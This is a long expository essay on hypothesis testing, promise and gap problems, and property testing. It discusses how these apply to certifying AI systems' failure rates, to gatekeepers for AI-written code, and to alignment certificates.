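The rationals can be distinguished from the rationals shifted by √2 because the shifted numbers can also be listed. The tester can go through both lists together, as Cover did with one, and pick the earliest number that agrees with the observed share of heads. If p is on either list, the test eventually settles on it. But each set contains numbers arbitrarily close to every member of the other, so neither error has a uniform bound.

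The pair p ≤ 1/2 and p > 1/2 has the form of an ordinary safety rule with no gap. The first set is closed, so a tester can limit the error on that side. No real coin is perfectly fair, so the tester could leave out p = 1/2. Each side is then both open and closed relative to the remaining coins, which makes the hypotheses decidable in Genin and Kelly's sense. This allows a useful test with three verdicts, but a test that must always give one of two verdicts still cannot control both errors, because coins at 49.999% and 50.001% remain.

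### Suspending judgement

If a reading falls exactly on the line between the outputs that lead to "accept" and those that lead to "reject", no finite number of decimal places is enough to tell which side it is on. Boeken and colleagues therefore add the third verdict, *suspension of judgement*, for a region in between where the test recommends neither.

The third verdict, "undecided", is also useful when each observation has only two possible outcomes, like a coin flip. Suppose a tester again applies the 1% limit on harmful answers to a sample of 10,000 independent answers, passes models with at most 83 harmful answers, fails those with at least 118, and returns "undecided" otherwise. The chance of failing a model below the limit, or of passing one above it, is then less than 5%, however close the model is to the limit. As the sample grows, the tester can move the two cutoffs apart so that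 the highest chance of a wrong verdict for any model falls toward zero.

The drawback is that the test often gives no verdict. This happens about three quarters of the time for models with failure rates of 0.9% or 1.1%, and about 91% of the time for models very close to the 1% limit. Collecting more answers makes a verdict more likely for any particular model, but at every sample size, some models are close enough to the limit to get no verdict nine times in ten. The gap therefore remains, as a range of failure rates around the limit for which the test will probably give no verdict.

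The error rates depend on what the authority does with undecided models. If it refuses them a certificate, it wrongly rejects the 0.9% model about 75% of the time. If it lets them onto the market, it admits the 1.1% model about 77% of the time. Boeken and colleagues note that no way of merging the third verdict into one of the other two keeps the two-sided guarantee. The third verdict therefore helps an authority that has a real third option, such as more testing or a limited release, but otherwise only postpones the problem.

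### When both errors vanish uniformly

The most demanding theorem of Boeken and colleagues concerns tests that read every observation to one fixed precision, and whose chances of a wrong verdict and of suspension both go to zero uniformly. It assumes independent draws from one distribution, on a space of outputs with a suitable notion of distance. Such a test exists under two conditions:

- the two sets of systems lie a positive distance apart, in a metric that matches the weak topology;
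- the distribution of the observed outputs approaches the true one at a common rate for all systems in both sets.

Conversely, if such a test exists, the *closures* of the two sets have no system in common. The closure of a set is the set plus everything its members approach. Removing the fair coin therefore doesn't help. The coins below 1/2 and the coins above 1/2 both approach it, so it lies in both closures even though it belongs to neither set. By the continuity argument, no uniform test can exist.

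Disjoint closures are slightly less than a positive distance. Imagine devices that always output a whole number k from 2 upwards, and others that always output k + 1/k. No device is a limit of devices of the other kind, yet for large k the outputs of the two kinds come as close as one likes, and an instrument with fixed precision cannot separate them. The two conditions coincide if the space of outputs is complete and the systems cannot drift off to infinity in this way (technically, if together they form a precompact set). Failure rates all lie between 0 and 1, so they meet this requirement automatically. *For failure rates, therefore, a test can drive both errors to zero uniformly if and only if p0 and p1 are a positive distance apart.*

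The proof also provides a test, which compares the distribution of the observed outputs with both sets and accepts a set if the distribution is within a distance γ of it, where γ is less than half the separation. For large enough n, the probability that the test fails to give the right verdict is at most exp(−nγ²/8). The required sample size therefore grows with the inverse square of the separation, as it does for inspection plans.

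Some distinctions have no such separation to start from. One example is whether a lending model's decisions are independent of an applicant's sex once the applicant's income is known, with income on a continuous scale. Any pattern of decisions can be made to satisfy this independence by shifting incomes by tiny amounts so that no two different kinds of applicant share exactly the same income, because income alone then determines everything else. Patterns with dependence also lie arbitrarily close to every pattern. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no finite-precision test of such a conditional independence is even eventually right about every case. Testing becomes possible if applicants with nearly equal incomes must get nearly equal treatment on average, with a common limit on how fast treatment can change with income. This assumption restores uniform control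 of the error under independence, and it can itself be tested. In causal inference, by contrast, Ibeling and Icard's *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) uses the link between open sets and verifiable hypotheses to show that the assumptions behind valid causal conclusions are statistically unverifiable in principle.

### Sequential tests that need no gap

A serious objection is that the gap is needed only when the number of observations is fixed, and that a tester willing to keep sampling can do without it. Wald's test needs p0 and p1 to differ, but other sequential tests need only a boundary. For every system off the boundary, they keep both errors below a chosen limit and stop with probability one. A real model will hardly ever have a failure rate of exactly 1%, so the exception at the boundary seems harmless.

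*Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* contains a test of this kind. Its authors designed it for dependent samples from a simulation, and independent tosses are the simplest case. To decide whether p is above or below 1/2 with at most a 5% chance of error, the tester checks the count of heads after 130 tosses, and again each time the number of tosses has grown by about 30%. At check number i, after n tosses, the tester stops if the count differs from n/2 by at least

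√(n(ln(1/0.05) + 1 + 2 ln i)).

At the first check, the test stops if there are 88 or more heads, or 42 or fewer. At the twentieth check, after 19,004 tosses, 52.3% heads is enough to stop.

The error limit holds because a fixed allowance for error is divided among the checks. If p is below 1/2, the chance that check i wrongly returns "above" is at most 0.05/(e·i²), which is 1.8% at the first check, 0.5% at the second and 0.2% at the third. Over infinitely many checks, these bounds add up to just over 3%. In 1,000 simulated runs on a model of a biochemical pathway, the observed error rate was never above one in a thousand.

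The test also eventually stops if p differs from 1/2 by some Δ, because the count of heads moves away from n/2 by about nΔ, while the required difference grows only slightly faster than √n. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the average count reaches the required difference after about 800 tosses. At 51% it takes about 105,000 tosses, and at 50.1% about 11.6 million. When p is much further from 1/2 than the half-width of an indifference region, this test can need fewer tosses than one that uses the region. When the two distances are similar, the test that uses the region needs fewer.

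So the objection is right that a tester can drop the gap and still get reliable verdicts, but the tester then has no advance limit on how much testing a verdict will take.

In 1964 Farrell, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests*, showed that no cleverer design avoids this. Take any sequential test whose two errors stay below α and β on the two sides of a boundary. For some systems arbitrarily close to the boundary, the average number of observations is at least about

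2σ²(1 − α − β) · ln ln(1/Δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the distance to the boundary and σ² is the variance of one observation at the boundary. Farrell also constructed a test that attains this rate. The double logarithm grows extremely slowly, from 1.5 at a distance of one percentage point to 2.6 at a distance of one in a million, so the inverse square accounts for nearly all of the cost. "Some systems" is necessary because a tester can tune a test to do well at particular distances. But no tuning gets the average down to a fixed multiple of 1/Δ² all the way to the boundary.

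*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) extends Farrell's bound far beyond the standard families of distributions, and one of its examples shows where the bound's double-logarithm factor comes from. In the example, the two systems in each successive pair are closer together, but the tester can always tell from the first observation which pair is being tested. The double logarithm then disappears, leaving only the number of observations needed to separate that pair. Normally a tester doesn't know how far the system is from the boundary, and the extra factor comes from having to allow for every distance.

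They also give a lower bound that applies to each system separately. Suppose a certifier keeps testing until a model has earned a certificate, with at most a 5% chance of ever certifying one whose failure rate is 1% or more, and with certainty that every better model will get there in the end. The average number of answers is at least ln(1/0.05) divided by the average evidence per answer, which for a model with failure rate p is

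p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99).

| True failure rate | Average number of answers, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,900 |
| 0.9% | 57,000 |
| 0.99% | 5.9 million |

Farrell's paper shows that the test of a system exactly on the boundary runs forever with probability at least 1 − α − β, or 90% when both error limits are 5%. Systems just below the boundary get the verdict "above" at most 5% of the time, so by continuity a system on the boundary does too. The same argument, applied to systems just above the boundary, limits the verdict "below" to 5%, so the test has at most a 10% chance of stopping.

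If the sets of acceptable and unacceptable systems touch, therefore, no test with a preset limit on the number of answers can reliably separate them, even a sequential test. A sequential test that must end by 50,000 answers cannot separate two models any better than the best fixed test of that length. By the formula for inspection plans, that fixed test needs a gap between rates of about 0.86% and 1% to keep both error probabilities at 5%. An open-ended test can be sensible if the developer pays for each answer and may withdraw at any time.

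### Which side the boundary belongs to

A rule that failure rates must be "below 1%" and a rule that they must be "no more than 1%" differ only for models that fail exactly 1% of the time. Under the first rule, the compliant models form an open set, so compliance is verifiable, meaning a tester can limit false certification to 5% and still be sure of eventually certifying every compliant model. Under the second rule, they form a closed set, and the tester can only refute compliance. A test can eventually reject every violator while wrongly rejecting a compliant model at most 5% of the time, but no test can limit false certification to 5% and also be sure of eventually certifying every compliant model. A test that reliably certified a model at exactly 1% would also certify models slightly above 1%.

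An authority can solve this for a failure rate by changing one word. The distinction has more serious consequences when a claim covers only the boundary itself, as in "the new version fails exactly as often as the old one" or "this model never gives a harmful answer". Evidence can refute either claim, and a single harmful answer is enough to refute the second. But no number of favourable results can verify them, because a system that fell just short of the claim would produce almost the same record. A developer who wants a verifiable claim has to allow a margin, for example by claiming that the two versions' failure rates differ by less than half a percentage point, or that the model gives a harmful answer less than once in ten thousand requests.

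## Promise problems, from 1984

Computer scientists arrived at the gap differently, by classifying problems according to how much computation a solution needs. They found that this classification can be misleading if an algorithm also has to handle inputs that nobody cares about.

Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, studied how hard it is to break a public-key cryptosystem. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can easily decrypt it. An attacker has the public key and an encrypted message and wants the original. Even and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no problem by adding a guess and asking whether the original message, read as a number, is no larger than the guess. An attacker who can answer such questions can find a 100-bit message with about 100 of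 them, halving the range of possible messages each time.

The question makes sense only if the key is genuine and the text is an encrypted message. An ordinary decision problem would require the answer "no" in all other cases, and recognizing a fake key may be very hard. A designer could then prove that the decision problem is hard and conclude that the system is secure, even though an attacker with a fast algorithm could read every real message. The attacker doesn't care that the algorithm outputs "garbage" for fake keys. Even and colleagues therefore left those inputs out of the problem.

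### Two sets that need not cover everything

*On Promise Problems* (Goldreich, 2005), a survey of the twenty years after 1984, defines a *promise problem* as a pair of disjoint sets of inputs, the yes-instances and the no-instances. The two sets together make up the *promise*. An algorithm solves the problem if it answers yes on every yes-instance and no on every no-instance. It may give either answer, or none, on any other input. An ordinary decision problem is a promise problem whose two sets cover all inputs.

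In certification, each input is a whole system under test. Acceptable systems are the yes-instances, unacceptable systems are the no-instances, and systems in the gap fall outside the promise.

A promise problem can have many correct solutions. Suppose failure rates up to 0.5% are acceptable and rates of 1.5% or more are unacceptable. An inspector who knew every rate exactly could pass only the models at or below 0.5%, or pass every model below 1.5%. Both policies solve the problem, although only the second passes the models in the gap.

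Goldreich argues that promise problems are the normal case and that people overlook this because the promise is often easy to check. For example, a textbook problem may begin "given a planar graph", meaning a network that can be drawn flat without crossing lines. Computers recognize these networks quickly, so requiring the answer "no" for everything else does no harm. Suppose instead that the problem begins "given a network with a round trip that visits every point once" and asks whether the network also contains a loop of four points. Finding such a loop is easy, but recognizing networks with a round trip is very hard, so requiring the answer "no" for all other networks would make the problem hard.

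### Approximation as a gap problem

A *gap problem* is a promise problem that classifies inputs by a numerical value, using two thresholds a < b. Inputs with a value of at least b are yes-instances, those with a value of at most a are no-instances, and those with a value in between are excluded. Anyone who can estimate the value closely enough can solve the problem by comparing the estimate with a number between a and b.

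The reverse also works. Suppose a puzzle has 100 solutions, and a solver can distinguish "at least N solutions" from "fewer than N/2" for any N. If the solver is run with N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it must answer yes up to 64 and no from 256 onwards. At 128 the puzzle falls in the gap, so the solver may give either answer. Whichever it gives, the largest N with a yes is 64 or 128, and both are within a factor of two of the true count.

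A wider gap always reduces the amount of data a statistical test needs, but it may not make a computational problem any easier. Goldreich reports two theorems of Johan Håstad about problems that are *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One concerns groups of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other. For networks of N points, it is NP-hard to distinguish those with such a group of size N^0.75 from those with none of size N^0.25. When N is a million, these sizes are about 31,600 and 32.

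The other theorem concerns logical formulas made of clauses with three terms each. The yes-instances are formulas for which some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. In the no-instances, every assignment satisfies less than a fraction s of the clauses. Every such formula has an assignment that satisfies at least 7/8 of its clauses, so if s is 7/8, there are no no-instances and an algorithm can always answer yes. For any fixed s above 7/8, the problem is NP-hard.

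### Repeating a randomized program

A randomized program tosses coins as it runs, so its output can vary on the same input. Let q be the probability that it outputs yes. The promise is that q is either at least c or at most s, where s is smaller than c, and the tester must determine which by running the program. Goldreich's version, for circuits with random inputs, has c = 2/3 and s = 1/3.

The tester runs the program n times and answers yes if the share of yes outputs is at least halfway between s and c. If q is at least c, the tester can be wrong only if the share falls short of q by at least h = (c − s)/2.

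To bound the chance of that, let D be q minus the result of one run, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. D averages zero, and its two possible values are 1 apart. A standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding then says that, for every positive λ, the average of e^(λD) is at most e^(λ²/8). Since the runs are independent, the corresponding average for the sum of all n values of D is at most e^(nλ²/8). A positive quantity reaches any given level with probability at most its average divided by that level, so the sum reaches nh with probability at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnh). Choosing λ = 4h makes this e^(−2nh²), or

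e^(−n(c − s)²/2).

The same argument covers programs with q at most s. Both errors are therefore at most γ once

n ≥ 2 ln(1/γ) / (c − s)².

| c and s | Runs for errors of at most 5% | Runs for errors of at most one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 54 | 249 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 600 | 2,764 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 14,979 | 69,078 |
| 0.501 and 0.499 | 1.5 million | 6.9 million |

The formula overestimates the number of runs needed (about 22 are enough for 5% in the first row), but the overall pattern is right. Making the errors 50,000 times smaller multiplies the work by less than five, while narrowing the margin adds as much work as it does for inspection plans.

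This is why the standard definition of an efficient randomized algorithm needs a margin. *Hardness vs. Randomness* (de Boer, 2024) defines BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve, by requiring a correct answer with probability above 1/2 + ε for some fixed ε > 0. Repeating the algorithm can then push the error below 2^(−p(n)) for any polynomial p in the input length n, with a reasonable amount of computation.

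Without a fixed ε, the number of runs needed can become impractically large. Take a formula with 100 variables and a program that sets each variable by a coin toss. If the formula comes out true, the program outputs yes, and otherwise one more coin toss decides. Then q is exactly 1/2 if the formula has no satisfying assignment and 1/2 + 2^(−101) if it has exactly one. To tell these cases apart with errors of at most 5%, the program must run about 4 × 10⁶¹ times, by the formula above for the number of runs. If a program tosses at most m coins, its q is a multiple of 2^(−m), so any q other than 1/2 is at least 2^(−m) away from it. This margin shrinks so fast as m grows that repetition becomes useless, and no single number of runs works for all programs.

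### What a verdict means

The test with 54 runs, c = 2/3 and s = 1/3 passes a program if at least 27 outputs are yes. A program with q = 0.6 is in the gap and passes about 95% of the time. With q = 0.5, it passes about 55% of the time, so two testers will reach opposite verdicts on it about half the time. Neither has made a mistake, because either verdict is correct for a program in the gap.

A pass is therefore evidence that the program is not in the unacceptable set, since a program with q at or below 1/3 passes at most 5% of the time. It is weaker evidence that the program is in the acceptable set. Likewise, a fail is evidence that q is below 2/3 but doesn't show that q is 1/3 or less. Extra runs don't change this, because they only reduce the errors outside the gap. With enough runs, the program with q = 0.6 passes almost every time, even though its q is below 2/3. A user who needs to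 know that q is above 2/3 has to shift the whole gap upwards.

### An unverifiable promise

The obvious objection is that nobody can check whether the promise holds. In cryptography, honest users make it hold by generating real keys and encrypting real messages, but in certification nobody ensures that systems fall outside the gap. Sampling doesn't let a tester check either, because it can't distinguish programs just inside the gap from those just outside it, at either edge. A reader therefore can't know whether a certificate is valid if it is valid only for systems outside the gap.

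The tester can word the certificate so that it doesn't depend on the promise: "A program that outputs yes with probability 1/3 or less would pass this test at most 5% of the time." This is true whichever program the tester has, including one in the gap. The tester can likewise tell developers that a program that outputs yes with probability at least 2/3 passes at least 95% of the time. Only the step from "not unacceptable" to "acceptable" depends on the promise, and the certificate can leave that step out. I think this answers the objection, though it makes the certificate weaker.

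Goldreich's rule is that algorithms that use a promise-problem solver as a component must also reach the right result however the solver answers outside the promise. Even and colleagues give an example in which the solver receives two formulas, with the promise that exactly one of them has a satisfying assignment, and picks that one. To find a satisfying assignment for a single formula, a procedure can set the first variable to true in one copy and to false in another, keep the copy that the solver picks, and repeat this for each remaining variable. If only one copy is satisfiable, the solver picks it. If both are, either choice works. If neither is, the choice doesn't matter, because checking the finished assignment will expose the failure. The procedure therefore works without checking whether the promise held. An authority can rely on certificates in the same way if it can accept either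 verdict on every system in the gap.

### Certifying every safe program

A tester who runs a program faces a statistical obstacle, because a limited number of outputs gives limited information. Even someone who can read the program's entire code faces a different obstacle.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper has the code and unlimited time. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden operation. A rulebook is *checkable* if it is finite and every program it covers has a finite certificate that a computer can verify in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no checkable rulebook covers all the safe programs and no unsafe ones.

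The proof uses programs of the form "simulate this other computation, and if it ever stops, perform the forbidden operation". Such a program is safe exactly when the other computation runs forever, so a complete rulebook would provide a certificate for every computation that never stops. We could then decide whether any computation stops by running it while searching for a certificate that it never does. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide this for every computation. The number of steps before the violation does serve as a certificate that a program is unsafe. For two other rules, neither compliance nor violation has a complete checkable rulebook: that a program must not leak a secret, and that it must eventually answer every request.

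A wide gap in behaviour would not help. If the program performed the forbidden operation a million times after the simulation stops, the safe and unsafe cases would be very different but just as hard to tell apart in advance. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "computational, not informational".

A promise can remove it if the promise excludes the right programs. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit but need not. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable list that contains every obligatory program and no forbidden one. This is a promise problem, with the optional programs in the gap. If the only obligatory programs are those that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognize them from their text. The Linux kernel's verifier for extension programs similarly admits only programs it can prove safe.

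The drawback is that infinitely many safe programs are rejected. For any sound rulebook whose verifier has n bits, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook does not cover. The program searches for its own safety certificate and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain that certificate, so the program never performs the operation. In a separate count of small finite models, a list that admitted only models that did not contain the forbidden operation covered 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

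Other promises leave the problem unsolved or make it slow to solve. Suppose every program is guaranteed to answer every input, and the rule is that the answer must always be 0. On input n, a program could simulate some computation for n steps, then answer 1 if the computation has stopped and 0 otherwise. This program satisfies the guarantee, but deciding whether it obeys the rule is as hard as before. If the rule covers only the first T steps, the gatekeeper can check it by running the program for T steps. But no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

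These are worst cases. Among 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that watching the first 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. But random instruction sequences are weak evidence about code from a capable AI model, and the proof concerns programs written to defeat the gatekeeper.

### Three demands on an alignment certificate

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers procedures that certify an AI system as aligned if its alignment score reaches a threshold. The paper defines three demands:

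- *soundness*: the procedure never certifies a system below the threshold;
- *completeness*: it certifies every system at or above the threshold;
- *tractability*: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal argues that a certification procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three. Exact solvers for neural networks are sound and complete for simple specifications on bounded inputs, but can take exponential time. Tools that calculate bounds on a network's outputs are faster and still sound, but leave some compliant networks uncertified. A procedure can be complete and fast by certifying every network, but it is then unsound.

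Much of this follows from the definitions. Soundness and completeness use the same threshold, so every system is either acceptable or unacceptable, with no gap between the two sets. Both also forbid any error, whereas a statistical test only keeps errors rare.

Agarwal derives the result from two separate barriers, one computational and one statistical. Checking a property of a standard feedforward network on all inputs is NP-hard, and for architectures that can run any program it is undecidable. Deployed language models have limited memory, so Agarwal applies only the NP-hardness result to them. The statistical barrier is that a fast procedure can query only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those and differ on others. Unlimited computing power would not remove this barrier for a tester who sees only outputs.

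In the paper's own example, each system outputs 1 on numbers above some cutoff θ between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal proves that a sound verifier limited to n queries must reject a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But the proof fixes the queries first and then places the boundary. If the boundary is known to be 0.05, a single query at 0.05 classifies every system correctly except the one exactly on the boundary. The promise that the system has a cutoff makes this possible. Without it, a system could give the right output at 0.05 and wrong ones everywhere else.

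Agarwal discusses another restriction, which limits the requests the certificate covers instead of the systems under test. In an experiment with a small network, a fast and sound method certified regions up to 49% of the intended area and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere in the larger regions, in which case they shouldn't have been certified. Restricting the requests doesn't remove the computational barrier either, since exact verification is NP-hard even on bounded inputs. The certificate also doesn't cover requests outside the region, and Agarwal notes that making the region match real use can be harder than the verification.

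For failure rates, combining a gap with random testing overcomes both barriers. If the test inputs are a fixed list, a system can be right on all of them and wrong everywhere else, however wide the gap. Random inputs solve that problem, but without a gap, some systems are still too close to the threshold to classify. With both, about 1,270 random inputs are enough to distinguish a system that is right 96% of the time from one that is right 94% of the time, with a 5% chance of each kind of error. Running a network on that many inputs is quick.

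Even deciding whether a network is right on *every* input becomes easy if the only alternative is that it fails on at least 1% of them, because the zero-failure rule with 299 random inputs is then enough. A network that fails on one input in a million is in the gap and will pass this test 99.97% of the time.

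## Property testing, from 1996

A network known to be either right on every input or wrong on at least 1% of them is easy to judge because there are no near misses. *Property testing* applies this idea to any large object and any property. The tester chooses a number ε, and the test must accept objects that have the property and reject those that would need changes in more than a fraction ε of their parts to acquire it. The objects in between form the gap. Factory inspectors set their gap between two failure rates, but measuring the fraction of parts that must change also works for properties that no failure rate describes, such as whether a list is in order.

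### From checking programs to checking any object

The field grew out of the problem of checking a program without a second, trusted program to compare it with. Ron's *Algorithmic and Analysis Techniques in Property Testing* describes a test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld designed for programs that should compute a linear function. The inputs are strings of bits, added bit by bit without carrying. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The test draws x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation. A linear function always passes. If the program disagrees with every linear function on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the equation fails for more than a fraction ε of pairs. About 2/ε repetitions will then usually find a failure, however long the inputs are.

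Rubinfeld and Sudan (1996), in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing*, showed what makes such tests work and gave property testing its first explicit definition. They studied functions that should be polynomials of degree at most d. The values of such a polynomial at d + 2 evenly spaced points satisfy a certain equation. For a straight line, for example, the value at the middle of three evenly spaced points is the average of the other two. Rubinfeld and Sudan showed that this characterization is *robust*, meaning that a function far from every such polynomial breaks the equation at many sets of points. According to Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests*, a function at distance δ from these polynomials fails a single random check with probability at least the smaller of δ/2 and a quantity of order 1/d².

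In this early work, ε was the share of inputs on which a program could be wrong. In *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron turned it into a distance for objects of any kind. Many of their examples were graphs, networks of points with some pairs joined. They showed how to test several graph properties with a number of queries that depends on ε but not on the graph's size.

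### Definitions

Suppose the object is a list of n entries. The *normalized Hamming distance* between two lists of the same length is the share of entries in which they differ. The lists 10110 and 10011 differ in two of their five entries, so their distance is 0.4. The distance from a list to a property is its distance to the nearest list that has the property. A list is *ε-far* from the property if this distance is more than ε, and *ε-close* otherwise.

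A tester is given n and ε and can read any entries in the list. It must accept every list that has the property and reject every ε-far list, in each case with probability at least 2/3. The 2/3 is a convention, since a majority vote over repeated tests can lower the chance of error. The query complexity, here the number of entries read, depends on n and ε.

Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, presents this as a promise problem. The acceptable set is the property itself, and the unacceptable set contains everything ε-far from it. Even an object with a single fault is therefore in the gap, and a tester may reject it. (Tolerant testers, which came later, must accept slightly imperfect objects too.)

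A tester has *one-sided error* if it never rejects an object that has the property, and *two-sided error* if it can wrongly accept or wrongly reject. A one-sided tester can reject only when it has found proof that the object lacks the property, and finding proof can require reading much of the object. For example, suppose a list of a million entries has the property if more than half of them are ones. Proving that a list lacks the property takes half a million zeros, so a one-sided tester must read at least half the list before it can reject. A two-sided tester with ε = 1% can read 30,000 random entries and accept if more than 49.5% of them are ones.

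### Is the list all zeros?

Let a 1 stand for a fault and a 0 for its absence, and let the property be that a list contains no faults. The tester reads 2/ε entries at random and accepts if they are all zeros. A perfect list always passes. If the list is ε-far from perfect, more than a fraction ε of its entries are ones, and each look misses them with probability below 1 − ε. The chance that every look misses is at most

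(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e⁻² ≈ 13.5%.

For ε = 1%, this takes 200 looks, whether the list has a thousand entries or a trillion. With 300 looks, the chance of a miss falls below 5%, as in the zero-failure rule of factory inspection.

Without ε, the tester must also catch a list with a single 1 in a random place. Every entry it reads before finding the 1 is 0, just as in a perfect list, so the entries it has read can't guide its search. After reading q of the n entries, it has found the 1 with probability at most q/n. A one-sided tester therefore needs to read two thirds of the list to succeed two times in three. A two-sided tester can read somewhat less by sometimes rejecting lists in which it has seen only zeros. But it must accept perfect lists two times in three, so it can do this at most a third of the time, and it still has to read half the list. For a list of a million entries, that means reading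 500,000 entries instead of 200.

### Is the list sorted?

In the all-zeros problem, a single entry can reveal a fault, but showing that a list of numbers is out of order requires reading two entries that are in the wrong order. Ron shows that the obvious method, reading some random entries and checking that they increase, fails on the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. Half of the entries must change before the list is sorted, but the only entries out of order with each other are neighbouring pairs such as 2 and 1. In a list of a million entries, a random sample of 500 contains such a pair only about 12% of the time. To have a good chance of finding one, the sample has to grow in proportion to √n, where n is the length of the list.

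Ergun and colleagues found a much faster test, which uses binary search, the standard way of searching a sorted list. To find a value, binary search compares it with the middle entry, then continues in the left half if the value is smaller or the right half if it is larger. Each step halves the part that remains, so a list of a million entries takes at most 20 steps.

The test has three steps:

1. Pick 2/ε positions at random.
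2. Read the value at each position, then search the list for that value.
3. Reject if any search fails to end at the position the value came from, and accept otherwise.

A search for 70 in the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 70, 50, 60 starts at 40, moves right to 50, then right again to 60, where it ends. It never finds 70, so the test rejects if it picks the fifth position. Searches for the other six values succeed.

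If a list is sorted and its values are all different, every search succeeds, so the test always accepts. If some values are equal, the tester can break ties by position. To show that the test usually rejects lists ε-far from sorted, call a position good if the search for its value succeeds, and bad otherwise. Take two good positions, with the first to the left of the second. Their searches start at the same middle entry and follow the same path until some entry u, where they part or one of them ends. The first position is at u or to its left, and the second is at u or to its right. Because both searches succeeded, the first value is no larger than the value at u and the second is no smaller, so the two values are in the right order.

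This holds for every pair, so the good positions form a sorted list. Giving each bad position the value of the nearest good one sorts the whole list. A list that is ε-far from sorted therefore has more than εn bad positions, and 2/ε random picks miss them all with probability at most e⁻², as in the all-zeros test.

For a million entries and ε = 1%, the test needs about 4,000 looks. Unlike the all-zeros test, it needs more looks as the list grows, but the increase is slow. For fixed ε, every tester's number of looks must grow at least in proportion to log n. But if the entries are only zeros and ones, Goldreich gives a test that needs a number of looks proportional to 1/ε, whatever the length.

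### What a small ε costs

How fast the number of queries grows as ε shrinks depends on how often a small random part of an ε-far object contains evidence of a fault. For graphs, such parts can be extremely rare.

Suppose the property is that a graph contains no triangle, meaning three points all joined to one another. A graph's distance from the property is the number of joins that must be added or removed to give it the property, divided by n², where n is the number of points. The tester picks some points at random, looks at every pair among them, and rejects if it sees a triangle. Gishboliner and Shapira (2025), in *Polynomial Property Testing*, trace the proof that this works to Ruzsa and Szemerédi. In any graph ε-far from triangle-free, the share of three-point sets that are triangles is at least some positive amount that depends only on ε. The number of points the tester needs therefore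 doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

But the share of three-point sets that are triangles can be tiny. In some graphs, every join belongs to exactly one triangle, so destroying all the triangles requires removing a third of the joins, yet a random set of three points is very unlikely to be a triangle. Mathematicians expanded such graphs to prove that the sample must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(c·log(1/ε)) for some constant c, which is faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. The best upper bound that Gishboliner and Shapira report is a tower of exponents, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, whose height is proportional to log(1/ε). A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. In 2025 it was still unknown whether a bound smaller than a tower exists.

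Other graph properties can be tested with far smaller samples. One is that the points can be coloured with k colours so that no two joined points share a colour. Gishboliner and Shapira report that a sample of size polynomial in k/ε is enough to test this and many other properties that concern dividing a graph into parts.

| Property | Looks needed, apart from constant factors |
|---|---|
| All entries are zero | 1/ε |
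| A function is linear | 1/ε |
| More than half the entries are ones | 1/ε² |
| A list of n different values is sorted | (log n)/ε |
| A graph can be coloured with k colours | a power of k/ε |
| A graph has no triangles | more than any power of 1/ε |
| A list belongs to a certain error-correcting code | n, even for ε = 10% |

The last row shows that a test may have to read many entries even when there is a gap. Goldreich describes a set of lists, an error-correcting code, in which any 5% of the entries of a randomly chosen member look exactly like coin tosses. Nearly all lists of real coin tosses are 10%-far from the code. A tester who reads at most 5% of the entries can't distinguish a random member of the code from a list of real coin tosses, so even with this wide gap, the number of entries the tester must read grows in proportion to the length of the list.

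At the other extreme, the distance can make a test trivial. For example, changing at most one entry gives any list of n entries an even number of ones, so every list is within 1/n of having that property. Unless ε is smaller than 1/n, a tester can accept every list without reading any entries, and a pass gives no information about the list.

How distance is measured can also change a problem's difficulty. Håstad proved that distinguishing graphs by the size of their largest clique, a set of vertices all joined to each other, is NP-hard even with a wide gap. Ron contrasts this with measuring distance by the number of missing edges. The tester then has to distinguish graphs in which a certain fraction of the vertices form a clique from those in which every set of that size lacks more than εn² edges, where n is the number of vertices. The time this takes depends only on ε.

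### One catastrophic input in a billion

The main objection to using property testing for safety is that it is likely to miss rare faults, however serious. If a system has a billion possible inputs and behaves catastrophically on one of them, its distance from a perfect system is 10⁻⁹. With ε = 1%, the 200 looks would include the faulty input about once in five million tests. Setting ε just below 10⁻⁹ would require two billion looks, more than trying every input would take.

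The objection is correct for a distance that counts all inputs equally. Goldreich lists several situations in which an approximate verdict is worth having. In one, objects close to having the property are nearly as useful as those that have it, or are easy to repair. That doesn't apply here, because the harm from a catastrophic answer doesn't depend on what share of the inputs produce it. In another, the objects a tester will meet either have the property or are far from it, but nobody can assume this about faults in a complicated system. In a third, the quick test is run first and only the systems that pass are examined closely. This use survives the objection, but the close examination then has to find the rare fault.

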